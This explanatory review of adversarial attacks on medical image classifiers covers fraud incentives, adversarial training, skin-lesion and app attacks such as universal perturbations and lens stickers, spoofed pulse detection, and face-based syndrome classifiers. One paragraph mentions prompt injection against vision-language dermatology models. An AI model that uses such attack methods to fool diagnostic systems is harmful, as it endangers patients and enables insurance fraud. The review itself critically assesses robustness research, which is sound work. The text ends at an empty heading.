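Researchers disagree about how much robust accuracy matters in a clinic. Some see crafted perturbations as a security problem and want developers to harden medical models against them. Others would train on adversarial examples even if nobody attacked, because they think it makes a model rely on better evidence. A third group thinks the worst case is the wrong thing to measure and would rather know how often a classifier errs when the light changes or the camera shakes.

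### A security problem with money behind it

The security argument starts with medical billing. Finlayson and colleagues cite US health spending of about $3.3 trillion in 2016 and an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Much of this fraud needs no hacking. In upcoding, for example, a provider bills for a more expensive service than the one performed. Insurers already use software to catch this, and Finlayson and colleagues expect them eventually to require an algorithm's confirmation of some diagnoses before they pay, which would give people a financial incentive to manipulate the algorithm's output.

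Dermatology is the clearest example in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), because US dermatologists earn more the more procedures they perform. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer could respond by requiring a melanoma classifier to approve each mole removal. Finlayson and colleagues expect that fraudsters would first submit pictures of other patients' moles, and would turn to perturbations only once insurers began to check identity. Fraudsters could also choose only borderline moles, on which doctors disagree, so that a human reviewer would find it hard to prove the classifier wrong.

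Insurers and drug companies also have motives to manipulate images. An insurer that must pay for eye surgery after a positive scan could save money by perturbing mildly positive scans so that they are classified as negative. Drug companies have even more at stake. One study put the median revenue of a cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion four years after approval.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that medicine is easier to attack than most fields. Medical images are highly standardised, so a perturbation doesn't have to work when the angle or lighting changes. This is truer of dermoscopic images than of phone photographs. Hospitals also update their software slowly. In 2013, most still used disease codes published in 1978, though their replacement had come out in 1990. A known weakness in a classifier could similarly go unfixed for years.

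Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues still did not demand that models be robust before deployment. They thought that withholding vulnerable algorithms might do more harm than good, because the algorithms could help millions of patients and nobody was close to making them robust. They preferred to store a hash of each image when it was captured.

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, go further. They want regulators to make adversarial robustness testing mandatory for medical AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration to weigh robustness alongside accuracy when it approves products. Their experiments give this proposal little support. Their attack results come from Nightshade, a tool that corrupts a model's training images, whereas the attacks in question alter images given to a trained model. They report that adversarial training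 made these attacks less successful, but they don't give a perturbation budget. The proposal therefore depends mainly on the argument about incentives and on attacks reported by other researchers. A mandatory test would also need an agreed method, and Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, found that studies of medical defences differ so much in their set-ups that their results are hard to compare.

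Although a motive exists, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects to framing the problem as one of security. Attackers change inputs to make a model err, but people who work with automated systems also change inputs to correct the model's mistakes, which Slee calls a workaround. When nobody knows the true diagnosis, an attack and a workaround can look identical. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid, expects the insurer's algorithm to refuse it, and words the record so that the algorithm approves. Slee argues that image hashes would block honest workarounds along with fraud, and that treating doctors as the likely attackers means taking the insurer's side. The same worry applies to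 adversarial training, because it makes a classifier's output harder to change even when that output is wrong.

### Better features, with or without an attacker

Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a doctor would recognise it. Suppose most of the melanomas in a training set come from one clinic, whose camera leaves a faint grain in every picture. A classifier can learn the grain and do very well on test pictures from the same collection, though the grain has nothing to do with cancer. A perturbation of a grey level or two can erase or imitate the grain, so adversarial training makes it useless as a clue, and the network has to find something harder to reverse, such as the outline of the lesion. But if the clinic also put a ruler in every picture, the classifier could still use the ruler as a clue after adversarial training, because no faint perturbation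 can remove it.

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, make this case for medical images. For a small budget, they approximate the worst-case loss as

max L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ\* · ∇ₓL + ½ δ\*ᵀHδ\*

where δ\* is the worst allowed perturbation and H is a table of how quickly each slope changes as the pixel values change. The first term on the right is the ordinary loss. Adversarial training has to keep the other two small as well, so it flattens the slopes and reduces the curvature. The loss then changes little in whichever direction the picture moves.

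The gradient that FGSM uses can also be drawn as a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how strongly the loss depends on it. For an ordinary classifier, the map often looks like static. Six radiologists rated such maps for X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and found that those from adversarially trained models pointed to the disease much better than those from ordinary classifiers. A doctor can use these clearer maps to check whether a diagnosis depended on the diseased area or on something in the background.

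This argument does not depend on anyone committing fraud, but it also appeals to people who worry about fraud. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, for example, hope that work on robust models will lead to algorithms that reach decisions for explainable reasons.

A fragile feature can still be medically real, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that losing such features can reduce accuracy. In a skin picture, a slight difference in colour or texture might be part of the evidence for melanoma, but adversarial training treats it the same as camera grain if the same small perturbation reverses both. A convincing saliency map doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, since a classifier can depend on the right part of the picture and still be wrong.

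### The likelihood of an error

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues stress that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident. They conclude that an otherwise good classifier can still be open to manipulation. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, think that worst-case tests may represent real medical use poorly. They propose to measure what share of the changes a picture might undergo would leave the classifier's answer correct. They call this probabilistic robustness:

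R(x, γ) = E over δ ~ Pr(· | x), ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of [ 1 if f(x + δ) = y, otherwise 0 ]

Pr(· | x) describes how often each change δ occurs for picture x, and γ is the largest change considered. If 97 of every 100 changes drawn from Pr(· | x) leave the diagnosis correct, R is 0.97.

The two measures can give opposite results for the same picture, as the linear classifier of the previous section shows. A computed change of one grey level made the classifier label the benign mole a melanoma, so it fails the worst-case test for that picture. A random change of the same size would have to lie almost 200 standard deviations from the average to do the same, so the classifier's probabilistic robustness there is effectively 1.

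The second figure is more useful for a clinic that expects blurred pictures but no fraud. It allows for some remaining risk, which a hospital can weigh against the benefits as it does with any other test. Zhang and colleagues use changes such as defocus, motion blur and shifts in brightness. On slides of bowel tissue, they found that high accuracy on clean images didn't guarantee high probabilistic robustness.

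But someone has to choose the distribution Pr(· | x), and a developer who leaves out badly lit pictures will get a figure that makes the model look better than it is. Attackers also don't draw changes at random. Ian Goodfellow, who helped devise FGSM, makes this point in a dissenting passage of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which he co-authored. FGSM picks out a vanishingly small set of pictures, yet it finds errors in most undefended models. He argues that, for security, the rarity of errors matters less than whether an attacker can easily find and repeat them.

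### Swapping the picture instead

In the rest of that paper, Gilmer and colleagues give a different reason to doubt the worst case. They could find no convincing example of a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable perturbation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, someone able to alter the pixels of a medical image could often replace the whole image. The usual tests assume that attackers can't do this. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that without a stated limit, an adversary may replace an image with any other.

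In medicine, an identity check can stop a fraudster from submitting another patient's image, but the fraudster could still use a generative network to make larger changes to the right patient's image. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) considers this less likely than the use of adversarial noise, because generative networks are hard to train and control, while noise kept within a small limit always leaves the image looking real. This argument becomes weaker as image generators improve.

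An identity check does not prevent an even simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack". The attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier gets the picture wrong. A dishonest dermatologist could photograph the same mole repeatedly, from slightly different angles, until the classifier called it malignant. If each photograph had a 10% chance of an error, and the errors were independent, ten photographs would give a 65% chance of at least one error. Photographs of one mole tend to get similar answers, so the real chance would be lower. Comparing hashes would not expose the fraud, because every picture would be genuine. The best technical protection is a low error rate under ordinary variation. An adversarially trained model would make this fraud easier if it made more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

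### Four questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that experiments could answer.

One question is whether attacks work in actual use. According to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), earlier work had assumed the attacker could feed data directly into the model. A fair clinical test would use a product already on the market, without access to its weights, and would submit pictures by the normal route, including any identity check and human review. It should compare computed perturbations with random noise of the same size and with repeated photographs of the same lesion. If the perturbations caused many more errors than either on several products, the security problem would be real. If they caused no more errors than repeated photographs, developers would have little reason to defend against them in particular. A confirmed case of fraud would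 settle the question sooner, but the lack of one proves little, because a fraudster would choose a perturbation that reviewers can't see.

Even where the threat is real, adversarial training may not be the remedy. Its gains have to hold up against strong attacks and against attacks the developers didn't train on. Gilmer and colleagues took the handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against small perturbations and changed only the background pixels, by any amount. The digits stayed readable, but robust accuracy fell to zero. For medical images, the deciding test would be whether a hardened classifier clearly beats an ordinary one under a suitably adapted AutoAttack, and also under patches, rotations and larger perturbation budgets. If the advantage vanished outside the training budget, most of the security case for adversarial training would fail, though the hardened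 classifier might still have learned better features.

The cost in accuracy matters to everyone, but how much cost is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by c percentage points and raises it on attacked pictures by g. If a share p of all pictures is attacked, the defence pays when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

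p > c / (c + g)

If adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5 points on ordinary pictures and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones, it reduces total errors only if attackers submit more than 11% of the pictures. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation, in which one defence reduced total errors only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The formula treats all errors alike, but a missed melanoma is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. To settle the question, researchers would need to train the same network on the same pictures with and without adversarial examples, then count both kinds of error on new patients. Anyone who recommends adversarial training for clinics without attackers has to show either that it doesn't lower accuracy on ordinary pictures or that it has another benefit that makes up for the loss.

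It is also unclear whether results from everyday photographs carry over to clinical imaging. Dong and colleagues think that defences will not transfer directly, because medical data sets are small and unbalanced and the part of an image that matters for diagnosis may cover only a few pixels. The most useful trial would compare three versions of a classifier on pictures from clinics and cameras not represented in the training data. One version would be trained ordinarily, one adversarially, and one on blurred, badly lit and rotated pictures. If the adversarially trained version made the fewest errors, there would be a strong case for adversarial training even where no attacker is present. If the third version did equally well, developers could get the same benefit with much less computation. Tools that diagnose from faces would need a separate trial, because they produce a ranked list of syndromes,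 and a result on moles can't show whether the correct syndrome stays on that list.

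## Attacks on skin-image classifiers

Attacks on skin classifiers differ mainly in what the attacker knows and can alter. In the easiest case, the attacker has the network's weights and edits each picture separately. In the hardest, the network runs in a commercial app and the attacker can only put something in front of the camera. Researchers have reported successes in both cases, but the headline figures need more correction for harder attacks.

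Much of the evidence also comes from one set of 10,015 dermoscopic images, known as HAM10000 or the ISIC 2018 set, which three of the main studies used. According to Allyn and colleagues, a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland collected them over 20 years. Two-thirds of the images show ordinary moles, and this imbalance distorts several of the results.

### With the weights in hand

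Finlayson and colleagues' white-box result dates from 2018 and is now mostly of historical interest, since nobody doubts that an undefended network fails under this attack. They reported that PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to zero and its area under the ROC curve from 0.858 to 0.000. This area is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Under attack, every melanoma scored below every benign lesion, so a hospital couldn't have corrected the errors by moving the cut-off.

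In a second experiment, they used a visible patch, a small image pasted over part of a picture. They trained a single patch to mislead the network on any picture, at any position and angle, and accuracy again fell to zero. When they trained the patch on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 1.37%, compared with 37.9% for the faint perturbations computed on such a copy.

Any patch can be expected to reduce accuracy somewhat, because it hides part of the lesion. To measure this effect, Finlayson and colleagues pasted in real pictures that the classifier had rated most typical of the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy fell to 67.5%, so about 20 points of the loss occur without a computed pattern, and the computation accounts for the rest. Any doctor who looked at the picture would see the patch.

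Allyn and colleagues had full access to their classifier and made it classify all 2,003 test images as moles. They kept their perturbations faint but gave no numerical limit on their size, so readers can't compare the strength of this attack with that of the others.

Their study is still useful because it tested whether people could see the perturbations, whereas Finlayson and colleagues called theirs imperceptible without testing this. The two observers on Réunion agreed with each other less often than expected by chance, which suggests that they weren't both detecting a real trace of the changes. But they saw only 50 pictures, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of altered pictures they flagged runs from 45.9% to 70.8%, so a modest ability to spot the changes remains possible.

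### One pattern for every picture

Computing a new perturbation for each picture takes time and requires access to each file. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, asked whether one fixed perturbation could be used for every picture instead. They trained seven network architectures on 7,000 of the ISIC 2018 pictures and tested them on the other 3,015. Accuracy averaged 87.3% across the seven and was 87.7% for their main network, Inception V3.

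They used the training pictures and full access to the network to build each universal perturbation, then added it to test pictures that had not been used to make it. They used FGSM for each update because it takes less computation than DeepFool and also allows targeted attacks. They limited the perturbation's size to a percentage of the average picture's norm. For the skin pictures, 4% of the ℓ2 norm is a typical change of about 6.6 grey levels per pixel value, and 4% of the max norm allows changes of up to 9.5.

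With the 4% ℓ2 budget, a single computed pattern changed Inception V3's classification of 92.2% of the test images, compared with 14.1% for a random pattern of the same size. Across the seven architectures, the computed patterns changed between 87.6% and 94.5% of classifications, so the choice of network offered little protection. Inception V3's accuracy under attack was about 8%, calculated from the published breakdown by category.

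The pattern made the classifier put most pictures into two rare categories, actinic keratosis (which in this data set includes an early form of skin cancer) and dermatofibroma (a benign growth). Hirano and colleagues suggest that this happened because the algorithm is designed to change as many answers as possible, and putting every picture into a rare category changes nearly all of them, since few pictures had that label to begin with.

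Under an attack with a fooling rate above 90%, the classifier still labelled 14% of the melanomas correctly. It labelled another 41% as actinic keratosis and 3% as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and it labelled none as moles. So 58% of the melanomas still received a label that should bring the patient to a doctor.

An attacker who wants images classified as moles needs a pattern that targets that category. Hirano and colleagues also computed targeted patterns, with half the ℓ2 budget. The one aimed at "mole" put 93.3% of all pictures in that category, but a random pattern gave 65.6%, since most of the pictures were moles anyway. A better measure of the attack is that it made the classifier label 77% of melanomas as moles. The baseline was much lower for the pattern aimed at "melanoma", which put 94.4% of all pictures in that category, against 12.2% with random noise.

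Two older, simpler architectures, VGG16 and VGG19, resisted this last attack better, at 40.4% and 64.6%. They were not more resistant in the other tests on skin images.

### What retraining achieved

Hirano and colleagues then tried to make Inception V3 more resistant to attack. They computed ten universal patterns against it and added a randomly chosen one to each image in half of the training set. They trained the network for five more passes on this mixture, then computed a new pattern against the retrained network and measured its effect. They ran this whole procedure five times.

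Adversarial training hardly helped against untargeted patterns. The fooling rate fell from 92.2% to 82.1%. Going by the breakdown, accuracy under attack rose from about 8% to about 19%, but most of that gain was accidental, because the new pattern after the fifth round pushed nearly all predictions towards melanoma. The classifier therefore got all the real melanomas right and 91% of the moles wrong.

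The favoured category also changed from round to round, from actinic keratosis after the third to benign keratosis after the fourth and melanoma after the fifth. The network seems to have learned to resist the patterns it had seen, while the algorithm found another that shifted its predictions to a different category.

Retraining worked better against patterns designed to produce a melanoma label. Their success rate fell from about 95% to about 30%, though about 10% of pictures receive that label without any attack. After the five rounds, the pattern still caused 30% of moles to be classified as melanomas. The targeted patterns were half the size, which may explain some of the difference between the two results. In both cases, accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same.

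This was a weak form of adversarial training because the network trained for five passes against the same ten patterns, which were soon outdated as the network changed. The result therefore gives little evidence of how full adversarial training would affect skin-image classifiers.

The procedure worked better on retinal scans, where the same five rounds cut the untargeted fooling rate from 70.2% to 13.1%. Hirano and colleagues used equal numbers of retinal scans from each category, while the skin set was badly unbalanced, and they suspect that imbalance contributes to the vulnerability. The retinal scans are also grey and highly uniform, unlike the skin images, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

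### From a surrogate to a network nobody can inspect

An attacker without access to the target network's weights has to compute a perturbation on a surrogate network and rely on it also fooling the target. This works when the two networks respond to the same changes in an image. They could do so because they share an architecture, training images or initial pre-trained weights, or because the change is so broad that almost any network would respond to it.

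Finlayson and colleagues attacked three medical classifiers using surrogate models with the same architecture. The attack worked least well on skin lesions, where accuracy fell to 37.9%, compared with 15.1% on chest X-rays and 0.01% on photographs of the retina.

Faint universal patterns transferred less well between different architectures. Hirano and colleagues found that patterns computed on Inception V3 changed an average of about 45% of classifications on the other six networks, compared with 92.2% on Inception V3 itself. Their targeted patterns didn't transfer, and the other networks assigned images to the target category about as often as they would have without an attack. This makes sense because a targeted pattern has to push an image across one particular boundary, which may lie in different places in different networks, while an untargeted pattern only has to push the image away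 from the right answer.

Oda and Takemoto got much higher error rates with a different kind of pattern. Before testing any real app, they digitally simulated their lens stickers on eleven networks. The patterns are broad, soft patches of colour, with no limit on how many grey levels they can change a pixel by. Patterns computed on ResNet-18 made nine of the ten other networks misclassify 79% to 92% of pictures. Random patches of colour gave error rates of 15% to 25%, barely above the networks' ordinary error rates.

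The most likely explanation for the difference is that a fine pattern exploits details peculiar to one network, while a colour shift disturbs something that every skin classifier has to use. The simulated stickers did have a strong common effect. Under the ResNet-18 pattern, a VGG-16 network labelled at least 75% of the pictures in every other category as vascular lesions (growths of blood vessels). But the two studies' perturbations differ in size as well as coarseness, so the results can't prove this explanation.

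The tenth network, a small vision transformer, made errors on only 44.3% of pictures. A vision transformer compares patches of the image with one another instead of sliding filters across it. The low error rate may reflect a weak attack rather than a safer design, because a pattern computed on the transformer itself caused errors on just 31.0% of pictures, while one computed on another network, EfficientNet-B1, caused errors on 47.9%. The difference was larger for MobileNetV3, a network for phones. Its own pattern caused errors on 49.5% of pictures, and EfficientNet-B1's on 89.1%.

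Athalye and colleagues count it as a warning sign when a surrogate attack works better than a direct one. In both cases the search for a pattern evidently went wrong, so the low figures are poor evidence that the network is robust.

All these transfer rates also overstate how well an attack would work against a company that trains its classifier on private images. Hirano and colleagues and Oda and Takemoto trained their surrogate and target models on the same images, starting from pre-trained networks each time. An attacker without the company's images would have to train the surrogate on different ones. Neither study varied the training data, so neither measured how much this would reduce transfer.

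### Attacks that need no fine control of pixels

An attacker may not need to compute a pattern. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues argued in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017) that rotating and shifting a picture is enough to fool a convolutional network. Healio's *Researchers find flaws in convolutional neural networks for melanoma diagnosis* (2020) reported on a letter in which dermatology researchers misled a skin classifier by changing a picture's colour balance or by rotating it. Healio calls both types of attack novel, but rotation, at least, had already been described outside dermatology.

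Sensitivity to rotation is a problem for a skin classifier because a close-up of a mole has no correct orientation. How well a network handles rotation depends partly on its training. Finlayson and colleagues trained theirs on images rotated by any angle and flipped horizontally and vertically. Hirano and colleagues rotated their training images by at most five degrees in either direction, so their networks had much less chance to learn that orientation is irrelevant.

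In a rotation attack, the attacker rotates a picture to many angles and keeps one that the classifier gets wrong. This is the same method as the repeated-photograph fraud in the previous section, but done in software. A nurse who holds the camera at an odd angle produces only one rotated picture, and the classifier will usually get it right. Any figure for the share of pictures "fooled by rotation" therefore depends on how many angles the researchers tried, and it will be higher than the error rate a clinic would see from careless photography.

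Healio mentions findings that classifiers' accuracy varied between pictures from an iPhone, a Samsung device and a digital camera, with no attacker involved. Allyn and colleagues cite another study in which changing an image's zoom, contrast, brightness or rotation was enough to change the diagnoses of an openly available algorithm.

An attacker can also change only one pixel, but by any amount. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* applied one-pixel attacks to skin images and other medical images. Some melanomas were misclassified as moles, but it was easier to make normal images be classified as diseased than the reverse, so the attack would be more useful for billing for unnecessary treatment than for hiding a cancer.

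Newer systems include vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words. They can be attacked by prompt injection, in which an attacker slips misleading text or instructions into what the model receives. This method is cruder and needs no surrogate or mathematics. *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, a 2026 study, tested how susceptible three of these models are to it. Each model assessed the same 52 dermoscopic pictures, half benign and half malignant, under four conditions. The study describes the main effects as large. Its evidence is limited, however, because all 16,848 recorded outputs come from those 52 pictures, and many of the benign lesions were unusual moles that are hard to classify even without an attack.

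### A sticker on the lens

The hardest setting to attack is a finished product that accepts pictures only from its own camera. Oda and Takemoto tested three such apps with the stickers described earlier. DermoApp classifies images as melanoma or not melanoma. SkiniveMD, which its developer markets to health professionals, covers more than 50 skin conditions, and Blemish Types sorts lesions into seven categories.

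Oda and Takemoto displayed ISIC 2018 pictures on a monitor and pointed a tablet at it, with and without a sticker on the lens. They tested DermoApp on 100 melanomas and 50 moles, and the slower apps on 20 of each. The abstract gives success rates of 50–80% for melanoma pictures, but these rates count every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the app also makes without the sticker. The table shows accuracy with and without the sticker computed on ResNet-18. The accuracy figures with the sticker are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

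| App | Melanomas missed, clean lens | Melanomas missed, sticker | Moles misread, clean lens | Moles misread, sticker | Accuracy, clean lens | Accuracy, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 4 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 75.3% | 42.7% |
| SkiniveMD | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Blemish Types | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 85.0% | 65.0% |

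The strongest result is for DermoApp, where the sticker changed the answer on 51 of the 67 melanomas the app had previously classified correctly. For Blemish Types, it changed the answer on 9 of 17.

The SkiniveMD result is very weak evidence on its own because it rests on a net difference of five pictures. With the sticker on the lens, the app missed seven of the eight melanomas it had recognised with a clean lens, but it recognised two it had missed. Oda and Takemoto report that the app's predictions were unstable, and they took the most frequent answer from up to three attempts. With two of the eleven stickers they tried, the app missed the same number of melanomas as it did with a clean lens.

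For the other two apps, a picture generally counted as wrong if any of up to three attempts was wrong, which produces more errors than a single attempt would.

A bigger problem with the physical test is that Oda and Takemoto don't report testing the apps with a blank film or random dots, although their digital simulation included random patterns as a control. Without such a control, it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from the computed pattern and how much from having any tinted film over the lens.

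The study's results give some reason to doubt that the computed pattern caused most of the apps' errors. In the simulation, the ResNet-18 pattern was nearly twice as effective against other networks as the patterns from MobileNetV3 and the larger of two vision transformers, with average error rates of about 84% against 44%. If the computed pattern were the main cause, the MobileNetV3 and transformer stickers should have done much worse than the ResNet-18 sticker on the apps. But DermoApp missed 83% of melanomas with the ResNet-18 sticker, 73% with the MobileNetV3 sticker, and 86% with the transformer sticker, the highest rate of all.

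The direction of the errors also fits this suspicion. The simulated stickers pushed classifications towards vascular lesions, but the real one mostly made DermoApp answer "not melanoma" and barely changed its answers for moles. A classifier might well do the same with any picture that has lost some contrast or colour, if the signs of melanoma are the first to disappear. The study shows that DermoApp fails behind this kind of sticker, but not whether the calculated pattern was needed or a blank film would have worked as well.

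The apps may also have been easier to attack than their closed design suggests. Blemish Types uses seven diagnostic categories, the same number as the public data set used to train the surrogates. If its developers trained it on those images, the attackers had an advantage that they wouldn't have against a classifier trained on private ones.

### Why noise is a different test

The term "black-box attack" is so broad that it can make very different methods seem comparable. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska report that three black-box methods reliably reduced the performance of convolutional networks on skin images. Their definition requires only that the attacker can't see inside the model, so it also covers adding random noise to an image, or noise that a mask confines to one region.

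Random noise is generated without computing it against the model or a surrogate, or using the model's answers to choose a more damaging version. A drop in accuracy under such noise is useful for judging how the classifier copes with a poor sensor or a badly compressed file, but it reveals almost nothing about what an adversary could do.

Hirano and colleagues compared random noise with a computed pattern of the same size on skin images. The noise changed 14.1% of Inception V3's answers, and the computed pattern changed 92.2%. A developer who tested only with noise would conclude that the classifier was fairly robust. Strong noise can cause the opposite mistake. If it makes the images unreadable, accuracy will also fall, and a report might count those errors as "successful attacks". A noise test is meaningful only if the report states the size of the noise and a person can still make the diagnosis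 from the altered image.

Random patterns changed 14.1% of answers on skin images, but only 2.4% on chest X-rays with the same percentage budget. Skin classifiers therefore seem somewhat fragile even when nobody is trying to fool them.

### Has anyone done this to a real clinic?

None of these studies documents an attack on a real patient's picture. Finlayson and colleagues put their fraud scenarios under the heading "Hypothetical examples". Oda and Takemoto believe they are the first to demonstrate an attack on medical apps in use, but they used archive pictures on a screen.

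None of the real-world attacks that Allyn and colleagues mention involved a perturbed image. They write that "several malicious attacks have been made in the real world", citing a study of how hospitals respond to data breaches and a security company's quarterly report on computer threats. Elsewhere they mention attacks on pacemakers and insulin pumps. These show that medical systems can be broken into, which is a precondition for some of the attacks described here.

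The risk depends on who is attacking and what they want. A dishonest dermatologist might want a classifier to call harmless moles melanoma. With access to the network's weights, the dermatologist could use a single pattern that does this for over 90% of pictures, and reuse it on every patient. The same targeted pattern failed completely on networks of other designs, so an attacker without the weights could not rely on it. The lens stickers are less useful for this fraud than for hiding a cancer. The sticker that misled DermoApp most often about moles, which was computed on MobileNetV3, made it call 13 of 50 moles melanoma, compared with 4 when the lens was clean.

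There is better evidence for attacks that make an app overlook cancers, but the motives for them are stranger. Oda and Takemoto suggest that the motive could be sabotage between app developers, revenge, or a patient's wish to avoid the cost of a specialist. The last is hard to follow, because a patient can avoid that cost by not seeing a specialist. Sabotage is more plausible, but the attacker would have to get a sticker onto the victim's phone.

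Finlayson and colleagues, Allyn and colleagues, and Hirano and colleagues all aimed their computed perturbations at networks they had trained themselves, while Oda and Takemoto attacked commercial apps only with physical stickers. None of these four studies submitted a computed digital perturbation to a commercial skin classifier, as a fraudulent insurance claim would involve, or had to get a picture past an identity check or a suspicious reviewer. Allyn and colleagues suggest that dermatologists could read one in five of the pictures themselves. If a fraudster altered ten pictures, the chance that no dermatologist saw any of them would then be only about 11%, though a dermatologist's reading won't help much if the cases are borderline.

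For people who use these apps today, the clean-lens results in the table are probably more alarming than the sticker results, because they show errors that would occur in ordinary use. Without an attack, DermoApp missed a third of the melanomas and SkiniveMD missed 12 out of 20. Photographing a monitor may have made the apps look worse than they are on real skin, and 20 pictures is a very small sample.

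## Attacks on classifiers that read facial photographs

There is much less evidence on faces than on skin lesions. Apparently no published study has tested a computed perturbation on a classifier that identifies genetic syndromes or autism from faces. The record is less clear for rosacea, acne, facial palsy and pain, so attacks on those tools may exist. One study directly attacked a medical model that uses facial images, but that model estimates heart rate from video. For syndromes, the argument has to start from attacks on face recognition, because many syndrome classifiers began as face-recognition networks.

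### A false pulse

Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, because the blood beneath it absorbs some of the light. Remote photoplethysmography uses these changes to estimate a pulse from ordinary video. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) attacked RPNet, a network that takes 135 frames of a face, each 64 by 64 pixels, and returns one point of the pulse wave per frame. Software then finds the strongest rhythm in 30 seconds of that wave and reports it as the heart rate.

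The attackers had RPNet's weights. They picked a false heart rate, drew a sine wave at that rate, and changed the video in 50 small steps to bring RPNet's output closer to the sine wave. Their algorithm resembles PGD but adds momentum. Each step follows the current gradient plus nine-tenths of the running total from earlier steps, which helps the algorithm get past small dips in the loss. No pixel value changed by more than one grey level. The attackers tried false rates from 20 to 240 beats per minute on videos of 11 people.

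They then adapted the attack to work with a lamp. A simple lamp lights the whole face, so they averaged the slopes over each frame to get one colour shift per frame. A lamp can't remove light, so they allowed only increases. It also has no access to the victim's real pulse, so they fitted a straight line through the colour shifts from the digital attack and made an LED's colour move back and forth along that line at the false rate. They placed the LED under the chin, outside the camera's view, and filmed four people. In one trial with a target of 180 beats per minute, they moved the LED closer every 30 seconds, and the attack began to work at the one-minute mark.

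Speth and colleagues count the attack as successful whenever the estimated heart rate is closer to the false target rate than to the real one. This definition includes dangerous errors, such as an estimate of 130 when the real rate is 70 and the target is 180. It also includes an estimate of 78 when the real rate is 74 and the target is 80, a difference no doctor would act on. They also report the error in beats per minute, which is more useful for judging harm.

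Pulse estimators are unusually easy to fool with faint colour changes because they measure the pulse from such changes and so can't learn to ignore them. Syndrome classifiers use features such as widely spaced eyes or a short nose, so in principle they could ignore a difference of one grey level. The heart-rate result therefore can't show whether syndrome classifiers ignore such small differences.

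### Why syndrome classifiers resemble face recognition

Developers of syndrome classifiers fine-tune existing networks too, but Sümer, Waikel and colleagues note in *Region-based Saliency Explanations on the Recognition of Facial Genetic Syndromes* (2023) that recent tools start from networks trained to recognise people. One of these tools is DeepGestalt, which Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues introduced in *DeepGestalt* (2018). They first trained it on CASIA-WebFace, a set of about half a million photographs of 10,575 people, and then on 17,106 photographs of patients.

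In *Improving Deep Facial Phenotyping for Ultra-rare Disorder Verification Using Model Ensembles*, Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues (2022) replaced that older base with ArcFace, a widely used method for training face-recognition networks. Their software aligns each face using the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, then shrinks the image to 112 by 112 pixels. The network turns the image into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. To compare two faces, the software takes the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

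During training, every person in the data set has a reference vector. The ArcFace loss for one picture is

L = −ln [ e^(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) / (e^(s·cos(θᵧ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos θⱼ)) ]

where θᵧ is the angle between the picture's vector and the reference for the right person, and the sum runs over the angles θⱼ to everyone else. The networks that Hustinx and colleagues used had s = 64 and a margin m of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees.

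The margin deliberately makes the task harder. Suppose a picture's vector lies 40 degrees from that of its own person and 70 degrees from that of the only other person in the data. Without the margin, the loss is practically zero and training would leave the picture's vector where it is. The margin increases the 40 degrees to nearly 69 in the loss calculation, which gives the right person a probability of only 0.80 and a loss of 0.22, so training keeps moving the picture's vector towards that of its own person. This separates different people's vectors well but does not limit how far a small change in the pixels can move a vector, which is what matters in an attack.

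Hustinx and colleagues turned the network into a syndrome matcher by training it further on photographs of patients, but they updated only the layer that produces the vector and the layer that classifies. Most of the finished network is therefore identical to a model that anyone can download. Training on patients didn't always help with syndromes absent from the training data, so their final system combines two patient-trained networks with an ordinary face-recognition network, of which an attacker could already have an exact copy.

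Even an unmodified face-recognition network captures a good deal of information about syndromes. In *Deep Learning-Based Analysis of Face Images as a Screening Tool*, Geremek and Szklanny (2021) fed ArcFace vectors to a linear classifier, which distinguished 15 syndromes and a control group with 84% accuracy. ArcFace was the best of the seven networks they tried on this task. But the patients' pictures came from medical papers and social media, and the controls' pictures came from a separate face collection, so the classifier may have learned some differences between the sources.

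### How an attack moves the vector

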